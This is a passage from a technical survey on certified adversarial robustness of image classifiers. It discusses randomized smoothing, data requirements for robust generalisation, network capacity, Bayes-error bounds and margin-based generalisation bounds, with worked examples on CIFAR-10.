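The gap therefore exists because the base classifier is more accurate under noise on training images than on new ones. Finite sampling raises the cutoff slightly for both sets, which widens the gap if more test images than training images fall just above the original cutoff.

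The average accuracy under noise does not determine the gap. Suppose $q$ is 80% at every training image, while half the test images have $q=100\%$ and the other half have $q=60\%$. Both averages are 80%, and the smoothed classifier labels every image correctly. But at $\sigma=0.25$ and radius 36/255, it can be certified at all the training images and only half the test images, a gap of 50 percentage points.

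The quantity $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q(x))$ plays the same role as the margin in a Lipschitz network. Cohen and colleagues note a result implying that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. As with Lipschitz networks, this limit guarantees almost nothing over the typical distance of 9.9 between a CIFAR-10 test image and its nearest training image, so the base classifier must learn to recognise new images under noise.

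### Why the base classifier trains on noise

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At $\sigma=0.25$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of $0.25\sqrt{3072}\approx13.9$, almost 100 times the radius 36/255. Images this noisy are unlike anything in a clean training set, so the standard remedy is to add fresh noise of the same strength to the training images.

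*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that the accuracy of smoothed classifiers collapsed at a lower noise level when they were not trained on noise. Training on noise also made unsmoothed networks more resistant to attack. However, *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) proves that training on noise cannot be expected to help without stronger assumptions about the data distribution, so its success on photographs depends on something particular to them.

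### Does noise prevent memorising?

Because the noise is longer than the distance between neighbouring images, it might seem to blur them together and stop the network from memorising any one of them. In high dimension this intuition is misleading. To tell two images apart, a classifier needs only the component of the noise along the line between them, and that component has standard deviation $\sigma$ whatever the number of pixels. For two equally likely images a distance $r$ apart, the best classifier cuts this line at its midpoint and mislabels a noisy copy with probability

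$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The closest two images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 sample described earlier are $r=3.61$ apart. The best possible error for this pair is below one in a trillion at $\sigma=0.25$, about 0.015% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 3.6% at $\sigma=1$. The classifier that achieves this error also certifies both images to the largest radius they can share. Each image has $p_A=\Phi(r/2\sigma)$, so its radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(r/2\sigma))=r/2$, which reaches the midpoint at every noise level.

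Two images alone therefore never blur enough to lose their labels, but many images together might. The chance that a noisy copy of one training image lies closer to another training image is at most the sum of $\Phi(-r_j/2\sigma)$ over all the others, where $r_j$ is the distance to image $j$. Overlap can seriously interfere with memorising once this sum approaches 1. If an image's nearest neighbour is 9.9 away, the sum over the other 49,999 images is at most 1.9% at $\sigma=1$, and cannot reach 1 until $\sigma$ is about 1.2. Most of the other images are further away, so the sum probably reaches 1 only at a larger $\sigma$. Images in tight clusters blur together at a smaller $\sigma$, but this does no harm if their neighbours have the same label.

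The experiments in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* used noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0. At these levels, a classifier could in principle identify a typical CIFAR-10 training image from its noisy copies. Training may not find such a classifier, because the network sees new noise in every epoch and must learn a whole region around each image instead of a single point.

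Gao and colleagues argue that noise does restrict memorising. Their theorem concerns a simplified classifier in which every training image votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the noise density at its distance from the input. For Gaussian noise, an image is sure to keep its label, whatever the labels of the others, if

$$\sum_j e^{-r_j^2/(2\sigma^2)}<1.$$

Above a critical noise level, this condition fails for at least one image, and the classifier can no longer reproduce every possible labelling of the training set. If the other 49,999 images were all 9.9 away from that image, the critical level would be about 2.1. In real data, the tightest cluster of images determines the critical level, which may be much lower. Exceeding that level does not necessarily affect images outside such clusters. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which can have other decision boundaries.

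They tested the idea by training a small network for 200 epochs on MNIST images with random labels, and repeated this for 30 different labellings. Without noise, the network reached 100% training accuracy every time. As the noise increased, training accuracy fell steadily, while test accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of chance. Noise evidently made these images harder to memorise. But the training loss was also higher with noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of true overlap from that of slower or less successful training.

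### The few measurements available

Few studies of smoothing have directly measured certified accuracy on training images. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy on the training and test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs. On all four, the gap shrank as the noise increased, and in one case test accuracy exceeded training accuracy. Both accuracies also fell, so part of the narrowing reflects a poorer fit to the training images.

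These results concern the clean gap. The certified gap could still be large, as in the example where the classifier labels every image correctly but certifies only half the test images. Gao and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifiers, but they reported the resulting accuracy only for the test sets, so the size of the certified gap under smoothing remains unknown.

A useful estimate of certified accuracy on the training set would not take much computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 training images would take almost nine days, but a random sample of 500 would take about two hours and give a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points.

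### Unlabelled data and the test figure

If poor generalisation limits certified accuracy on new images, more training images should help, even without human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary network on the labelled images, used its predictions as labels for the new ones, and trained the base classifier on both sets. The classifier's training loss penalised differences between its outputs on clean and noisy copies of each image.

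At $\sigma=0.25$, adding the extra photographs raised certified test accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean test accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. These are medians of three runs, and the baseline used the same network and training settings. The gain depended little on accurate labels. When Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 of the original labels, the network trained with the extra photographs still had higher certified accuracy than the baseline trained with all 50,000.

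In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman and colleagues started from a stronger baseline. They attacked the smoothed classifier during training and trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the attacked images. They then added either the same unlabelled photographs or pretraining on ImageNet. The table gives the certified CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in per cent, of the best network they found for each radius.

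| $\ell_2$ radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With ImageNet pretraining | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With unlabelled photographs | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |

Extra data helped considerably at small radii but hardly at all at radii of 1.0 and above. Larger radii generally require more noise, and the clean gap measured by Gao and colleagues shrinks as noise increases, so there may be less overfitting for the extra data to correct. Strong noise may also hide details that more data can't restore. The table doesn't include certified accuracy on the training set, which is needed to distinguish these explanations.

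### Pretrained denoisers

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier instead of training a classifier to recognise noisy images. For each noisy copy, the denoiser $D$ estimates the clean image and the classifier $f$ then labels the result. The certificate applies to the combination $f(D(\cdot))$, not to $f$ alone.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. Such a model works at a series of noise levels. At step $t$, it expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ with noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so the method picks the step at which

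$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

and scales the noisy input to match, with $\sigma$ measured on the model's own pixel scale. This combination outperformed earlier denoised smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any new training.

The denoised image still differs from the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that running many denoising steps is slow and accumulates errors. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images can reduce the mismatch. In the 2022 experiments, it raised both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radii up to 0.5 by a couple of percentage points.

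A denoiser can also contribute to the certified gap. If it minimised squared error perfectly on noisy copies of the training images alone, its output for a noisy input $z$ would be a weighted average of those images, with each image $x_j$ weighted in proportion to $e^{-\|z-x_j\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. At $\sigma=0.25$, if $z$ were a noisy copy of a training image, almost all the weight would usually fall on the original. The denoiser would therefore restore training images almost perfectly, but it would replace a new image with one training image or an average of a few. Actual denoisers must generalise much better than this, because they improve certified accuracy on test images, but they may still restore training images more accurately than new ones.

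With a pretrained denoiser, certified accuracy also depends on what data the denoiser and the classifier were each trained on. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments, the diffusion model used as the denoiser and one of the classifiers were trained only on CIFAR-10, while another classifier had been pretrained on a larger dataset. High certified test accuracy with the pretrained classifier may be due as much to the extra data as to the denoising. To measure the generalisation gap for such a combination, researchers would need training images that were used to train both models and test images that were used to train neither.

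## Why robust classification can need far more data than accurate classification

Lipschitz networks can certify nearly every CIFAR-10 training image but far fewer test images, so the gap cannot come from failing to fit the training set. One possible cause is a shortage of data, since a training set large enough for accurate predictions on new images may be too small for robust predictions. Two theorems show that this can happen even when a perfect or nearly perfect robust classifier exists. Both concern true robust accuracy, which certified accuracy cannot exceed, so their limits apply to every certification method.

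### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a simple problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each class is a spherical cloud of points in $d$ dimensions:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The learner doesn't know the vector $\theta^*$. Its length is $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

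To estimate $\theta^*$, a learner can multiply each training example by its label and average the results. For $n$ examples, this gives a vector $w$ equal to $\theta^*$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. The classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. If $w$ is rescaled to length 1, a new example's score in favour of its true class is roughly normal, with

$$\text{mean}\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sigma.$$

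With one example and $\sigma$ well above 1, the mean is about $\sqrt d/\sigma$, which is several times the standard deviation if $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. Under this condition, Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability. Each coordinate of $w$ is mostly noise, but the weak evidence from all $d$ coordinates adds up.

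An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can exploit the same addition. Moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against $w$ lowers the score by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$ when $w$ is mostly noise. With one example, this shift cancels the mean score once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1.25/\sigma$, which shrinks as the dimension grows. More examples raise the mean score in proportion to $\sqrt n$ at first, while the adversary's effect stays about the same. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows like $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

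The table gives typical errors calculated from these formulas for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with $\sigma=4.8$ and every coordinate of $\theta^*$ equal to 1 or −1.

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error at $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 17% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 0.5% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. If $\|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d$ and $\sigma\le c_1d^{1/4}$, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once

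$$n\ge c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\qquad\text{for } \tfrac14d^{-1/4}\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac14.$$

One example suffices at smaller radii. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. It assumes that $\theta^*$ is itself drawn from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ and that $\sigma=c_1d^{1/4}$. The expected robust error is then at least $\frac12(1-1/d)$ whenever

$$n\le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

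where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that may differ between the two results. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of one half, so below this number of examples, learning achieves almost nothing.

In the proof, $\theta^*$ is known only through the training examples. Given those examples, the best description of new points is two clouds of the same shape centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a shrunken version of the training average. If no coordinate of $\mu$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can move both clouds to the origin, where they coincide and no classifier can tell them apart. The adversary needs only one perturbation per class, which works on every new point in that class and against every learning algorithm.

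This theorem establishes how fast the number of examples needed grows with dimension. It doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is too small. In the table's setting, five examples are enough. The constants in the proof make the lower bound even weaker. At 3,072 dimensions it rules out only $n\le0.02$, and it would take about 28 million dimensions to rule out a single example. Schmidt and colleagues add that real images may have less noise, and that an algorithm with suitable prior information about $\theta^*$ could need fewer examples.

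### The cost depends on the kind of data

In a second model, each coordinate of $x$ is 1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern with probability $\frac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for a clean error of 1%. A linear classifier needs many more examples to be robust, and the number grows at a rate comparable to that in the Gaussian model. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 removes every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Two problems that need equally little data for accurate classification can therefore need very different amounts for robust classification.

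MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, behave like the second model. Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer and found that it needed far fewer training digits to reach the same accuracy under attack. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under a PGD attack than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. These results fit the theory, but they measure accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy.

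*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the difference in generalisation performance between a robust model and an ordinary one. This difference is separate from the certified gap, which compares a single model's certified accuracy on training points and new ones.

### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether robustness could multiply the data requirement by more than $\sqrt d$. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, Prach and Lampert constructed problems in which the requirement grows exponentially with the dimension.

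Their theorem holds for any number $n$ of training examples, with the input dimension set to $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$. The first $d-1$ coordinates of each input are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, which makes them a random corner of a hypercube. An arbitrary function $\phi$ assigns a label, 1 or −1, to every corner. The last coordinate is $\delta\phi$, where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number, so its sign gives the label.

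For $n=50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the dimension is 23 and the hypercube has $2^{22}$ corners, or about 4.2 million.

- A perfect robust classifier exists. It rounds the first 22 coordinates to 1 or −1 and applies $\phi$. No perturbation shorter than 1 can change its answer.
- Perfect clean accuracy is easy. The sign of the last coordinate always gives the right label, whatever $\phi$ is.
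- No learning algorithm can be much more robust than chance, on average over all functions $\phi$. An adversary with radius $\delta$ can set the last coordinate to zero, which leaves only the corner to go by.

The third fact follows from counting. The training examples cover at most 50,000 corners, so a new input falls on one of them with probability at most $50{,}000/2^{22}$, or 1.2%. At any other corner, the training data contain no information about $\phi$, and every prediction is wrong for half of the possible functions. The average robust error is therefore at least

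$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{50{,}000}{2^{22}}\right)\approx 49.4\%.$$

A classifier can still fit every training point robustly. Two different corners differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so balls of radius less than 1 around them do not overlap. The classifier can round the first 22 coordinates to recover the corner, then look up its label in a table built from the training set.

The certified gap depends on what this classifier does at corners missing from its table. The results below are for a certification radius slightly above $\delta$ but below 1, averaged over all functions $\phi$.

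| Answer at an unseen corner | Clean (train / test) | Certified (train / test) | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the last coordinate | 100% / 100% | 100% / 1.2% | 98.8 points |
| Always 1 | 100% / 50.6% | 100% / 50.6% | 49.4 points |

The first classifier has no clean gap but a certified gap of almost 100 points. The certified gap arises only because the classifier lacks information about the unseen corners, since its certificates on the training points are tight, it has enough capacity, and a robust classifier exists.

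More data would supply that information. To reduce the average robust error to 1%, the lookup table needs to cover 98% of the corners, which takes about 16 million random examples, and each extra dimension doubles that number. The new examples don't need labels, because the sign of the last coordinate gives the label. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use a similar idea for general classifiers. They split the expected robust error into an accuracy part, which depends on labels, and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under perturbation. Unlabelled data can reduce the stability part.

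The hypercube is a worst case. Because $\phi$ can be any function, the label at one corner does not help predict the labels of its neighbours, whereas similar photographs often show the same kind of object. The problem in the theorem also depends on $n$, which is fixed first. The theorem shows that a shortage of data can cause a large certified gap, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does so on CIFAR-10.

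### When exponentially many examples are enough

Prach and Lampert show that enough data solves the problem if some classifier is perfectly robust at $\ell_\infty$ radius $\delta$. Their nearest-neighbour bound is $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples for inputs in the cube $[0,1]^d$.

The proof divides the cube into $\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ boxes of side $\delta$. If a test point shares a box with a training point, the two are at most $\delta$ apart and have the same label, because points of different classes must be at least $2\delta$ apart. Perturbing the test point by up to $\delta/2$ leaves it within $3\delta/2$ of that training point and at least $3\delta/2$ from every training point of another class. The nearest neighbour therefore gives the right label, except possibly when there is a tie at exactly $3\delta/2$.

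It remains to bound the chance that a test point falls in a box without a training point. For a box with probability $p$, this contributes $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most $1/(en)$. Summing over all the boxes gives

$$\frac{\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d}{en}\le\frac{1}{37e}<1\%.$$

Prach and Lampert estimated how little of the cube is filled by photographs by measuring how quickly the distance to the nearest training image falls as the training set grows. By this measure, CIFAR-10 behaved like data with about 28 dimensions instead of 3,072. They calculate that the training set would still need at least $10^{31}$ images to bring the nearest one within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1. A network that learns patterns should need far fewer images than a nearest-neighbour classifier, so this figure doesn't estimate how many a network needs.

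### Looking for the same structure in CIFAR-10

The hypercube problem combines large features that are easy to fit but do not generalise with a tiny feature that generalises but is not robust. Prach and Lampert looked for both kinds of feature in CIFAR-10 by keeping only some of its principal components. The table shows the clean test accuracy of an ordinary network and the certified accuracy of a Lipschitz network at $\ell_2$ radius 36/255. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

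| Components kept | Variance | Clean test | Certified (train / test) | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 / 31 | 33 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 / 61 | 28 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 / 9 | 0 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 / 35 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 / 62 | 31 |

The first 16 components resemble the hypercube's corners. The Lipschitz network can fit them robustly, reaching 97% certified training accuracy without augmentation, yet even an ordinary network using them classified only 43% of the test images correctly. Components 513 to 3,072 resemble the tiny coordinate because they help clean accuracy but hardly help certified accuracy.

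Prach and Lampert combined these two sets and left out the components in between. An ordinary network then lost only 8 points of clean test accuracy compared with the full images, while certified test accuracy fell by 27 points. This is good evidence that the two kinds of accuracy depend on different information in the images.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the certified gap. Leaving out the middle components reduced certified accuracy by about the same amount on the training and test sets, so the gap barely changed. Augmentation may explain this, because it limits how well the network fits the training images. Comparing certified training and test accuracy without augmentation would be more informative.

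Low-variance components can still be large compared with the radius. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an image typically lies about 14 from the average image in $\ell_2$ distance. The part in components 513 to 3,072 has a typical length of about 2, some 14 times the radius 36/255. An adversary can't erase this part, as it can in the hypercube, though a much smaller change may be enough to hide the class. The Lipschitz network's 9% shows only that this network and training method failed to use these components robustly, and another robust classifier might succeed. The last 1,024 components are closer to the hypercube case, because their typical length is about 0.2, not much more than the radius. An ordinary network still reached 39% clean test accuracy with them.

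Prach and Lampert also found that doubling the training set raised certified test accuracy by about 5 points, which supports the data explanation more directly. There are three competing explanations. Any explanation of the certified gap must show why robustness is harder to achieve on new points than on training points.

### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

For some data distributions, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. If photographs had such a distribution, certified test accuracy would stay low no matter how much data a network was trained on.

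Prach and Lampert object that people recognise most photographs accurately and are not misled by tiny perturbations, so a classifier with both properties exists. Their own networks do show a trade-off on test images, where no setting of the loss gave both good clean accuracy and good certified accuracy. But a limited training set can produce such a trade-off by itself. In the hypercube problem, the first classifier in the table above is perfectly accurate but almost never robust on test points, and the second gives up half its clean accuracy for some robustness. A classifier with enough training data to cover the corners could be both accurate and robust.

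A trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the data distribution explains low robust accuracy on test points, but not why the network does better on training points. A network can be both accurate and robust on a finite set of well-separated points even if no classifier can be both on the whole distribution. The trade-off would contribute to the gap between training and test points only because the network had memorised its training points.

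### Insufficient expressive power

A network may be large enough to fit the training points robustly but too small to represent a robust classifier for all inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that the second task can require a vastly larger network.

A ReLU network with $Nd$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify all $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions if points of different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and the perturbation radius is below $\epsilon/2$. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 150 million, which is within the range of current networks. Smaller networks may also work.

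On new points, the required size can be exponential in the dimension. Li and colleagues arrange points in a grid with spacing of at least $2\epsilon$ in the first $d-1$ coordinates and give each point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above or below $\frac12$, depending on the label. As in the hypercube, this coordinate makes clean classification easy because a flat boundary separates the classes, and about $d/\beta^2$ examples are enough to learn one with a clean error of at most $\beta$. A robust classifier must instead reproduce the labels from the grid positions.

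The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. To be robust for every labelling of the grid, a network architecture would need a VC dimension close to the number of grid points, which is exponential in $d$. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of weights. So for some labellings, the robust error stays above a positive constant unless the network has at least on the order of $(2\epsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$ weights. For $2\epsilon=0.2$ and CIFAR-10's dimension, this expression is about $10^{358}$.

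Images may lie on a curved surface whose dimension $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Li and colleagues show that, for suitable surfaces, the required size is roughly exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, and that some problems on such surfaces do need exponential size. They cite work that reduced MNIST digits to about ten dimensions, for which an exponential requirement might be manageable.

This explanation predicts a gap between training and test points, and Li and colleagues conjecture that it accounts for the widely observed drop in robust test accuracy. But their grid also creates a shortage of data. A learner with 50,000 examples has no information about the labels at the remaining grid points, so even an unlimited network would fail there. Lack of capacity becomes the main obstacle only when the training set is large enough to determine the robust classifier.

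The overfitting experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that the network has enough capacity for the training images, but it may not have enough for the whole distribution. Enlarging the network and the training set independently can show whether the limit is capacity or data. If it is capacity, larger networks should improve certified test accuracy without new data. People recognise photographs robustly with brains of finite size, so the worst-case figure of $10^{358}$ presumably has little relevance to photographs.

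*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) uses expressive power to explain why ordinary training produces networks with poor robustness. Fitting a dataset robustly may be much harder than just fitting it, so these networks learn simple features first and ignore more complex robust ones. Ignoring those features can make a network vulnerable at its training points too, so this doesn't explain the gap in certified accuracy between training points and new ones.

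### Overlapping classes

Some images are ambiguous. For example, a dog photographed from behind might look like a cat. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because of such ambiguity. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases it. A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout the ball around each input, but near a boundary between classes, balls around inputs from different classes overlap, and the classifier can't give the points in the overlap both labels.

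They represent this by blurring the distribution of each class over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. They prove that blurring can't lower the Bayes error, because it can't reduce the overlap between classes. In one two-dimensional test problem, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. To bound certified accuracy, they assign each location to its most likely class after blurring. They then count every input near a resulting boundary as lost, along with the error that class overlap still causes elsewhere.

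For CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255, the upper bound is 67.49%. Zhang and Sun compare this with the best published result in 2023, which was 62.84%. The MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* is also below the bound, at 64.4%.

The bound requires the probability distribution of the images, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds the bumps together. With only a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the width of the bumps can create overlap that the real classes do not have. This overlap matters because most of the predicted loss on CIFAR-10 comes from images near the estimated boundaries. The original Bayes error contributes little, as Zhang and Sun estimate it at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

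The distances between actual images suggest much less overlap. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is 27 times the radius 2/255. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But a few annotators can disagree about an image that has a clear majority label, and this would reduce the best achievable accuracy only slightly.

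Attack results also cast doubt on the 67.49% figure. The PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* has an attack accuracy of 72.4% at the same radius. If the bound is correct, the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 4.9% of the test images, which is possible, though nobody has shown it.

Zhang and Sun derive their bound from only the data distribution and the perturbation radius, so it limits certified accuracy on new images for any classifier and training set. It doesn't apply to certified accuracy on a particular training set, where each image has one fixed label and the classes are far apart. If the bound were correct and a network certified every training image at 2/255, its expected certified gap would be at least 32.5 points. More data could then reduce the gap below that level only if the network certified a smaller share of its training images.

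## What generalisation bounds say about certified accuracy

The hypercube and the Gaussian clouds show that too little data can make the certified gap large. A generalisation bound instead gives an upper limit on the gap, based on the number of training points and some property of the network.

### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

If a classifier is fixed before the data are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its certified accuracy on $n$ random points exceeds its true certified accuracy by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 50,000 points and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.55 percentage points.

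Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to training points, because training picks a classifier that does well on those very points. Uniform convergence solves this by limiting the largest gap among all the classifiers that training could have picked. If there are $M$ of them, the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the bound on the gap with 50,000 training points is about 1,490 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 percentage points, so this bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

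Rademacher complexity replaces the count $M$ with a measure of how flexible the classifiers are on the actual data. Toss a fair coin for each training point to get a sign $s_i$ of 1 or −1, and let each classifier have a loss $h$ between 0 and 1. The complexity is

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E\Big[\max_h \frac1n\sum_i s_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

A set containing a single classifier has a Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ of zero, because the random signs cancel on average. If the classifiers in a set can produce every pattern of zero and one losses on the training points, then for any draw of signs one of them has a loss of 1 at exactly the points with a positive sign, so the complexity is one half. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss of every classifier exceeds its average training loss by at most $2\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. When the complexity is one half, the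 first term alone is 100 percentage points, the largest gap possible.

In the random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues, a Lipschitz network certified 91% of its CIFAR-100 training images at radius 36/255 and no new ones. A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture, the radius and the number of training points $n$, and that holds for every data distribution, must cover this case, so it cannot be much below 91 points. An informative bound has to use something that distinguishes this network from one trained on genuine labels, such as the size of its margins.

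### A margin bound for certified error

For a network with 1-Lipschitz scores, a point counts towards certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when its margin $m(x)$ exceeds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bound clean error, the probability of a margin below zero. Their proof replaces the yes-or-no count of errors with a ramp, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from zero to some $\gamma$. The ramp is necessary because a tiny change in the scores can flip a yes-or-no count. Starting the ramp at $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ instead of zero leaves its slope unchanged, so the same proof covers certified error. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

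$$P\big[m(x)\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\big]\le\frac1n\#\big\{i:m(x_i)\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon+\gamma\big\}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2R_A\ln W}{\gamma n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the fraction of training points not certified at the larger radius $\varepsilon+\gamma/\sqrt2$. The bound therefore guarantees that certified accuracy on new points at radius $\varepsilon$ is at least certified training accuracy at this larger radius, minus a penalty. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the penalty but requires larger margins on the training points.

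In the penalty, $\|X\|_2$ is $\sqrt n$ times the root-mean-square length of the inputs, so the main part shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. $W$ is the width of the widest layer, counting the input, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The last term covers the luck of the draw, as in Hoeffding's inequality. $R_A$ measures the network's complexity:

$$R_A=\Big(\prod_i\rho_it_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i(u_i/t_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

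The first factor is the product of the Lipschitz constants $\rho_i$ of the activation functions and the largest stretching factors $t_i$ of the weight matrices $A_i$. It equals 1 for a network of orthogonal layers with MaxMin activations. The second factor measures how far the weights lie from reference matrices $M_i$ chosen in advance, such as zero or the identity. The term $u_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$.

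The second factor makes the bound vacuous at realistic sizes. Consider eight square orthogonal layers of width 3,072, with zero as the reference. Each layer has 3,072 rows of length 1, so $R_A=3{,}072\times8^{3/2}$, or about 70,000. CIFAR-10 images have a typical length of about 14 once the average image is subtracted. Suppose the network certifies all 50,000 training images at radius 1, and the aim is to bound certified accuracy at 36/255. Then $\gamma=\sqrt2\,(1-0.14)\approx1.21$. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, the main part of the penalty is

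$$\frac{14\times70{,}000}{1.21\times\sqrt{50{,}000}}\approx3{,}600.$$

The penalty would have to be below 1 for the bound to be informative, which would take about 650 billion images. A better proof might reduce the penalty greatly, but not to zero. Prach and Lampert's overfitted MLP had a large certified gap despite margins of this size, so any valid bound must have a large penalty for that network.

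Bartlett and colleagues use their bound mainly for comparisons. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by $R_A\|X\|_2/n$ they were clearly smaller for the random labels. The network's Lipschitz constant also kept growing after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a margin bound without this normalisation isn't valid, since rescaling the weights can enlarge every margin without changing a prediction. These experiments concern clean error in ordinary networks, but they suggest that normalised margins contain information about generalisation even where the bound is vacuous.

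### Bounds for the true robust loss

The margin bound is relatively easy to prove because a Lipschitz certificate depends only on the scores at $x$, whereas the true robust loss is the highest loss anywhere in the ball around $x$.

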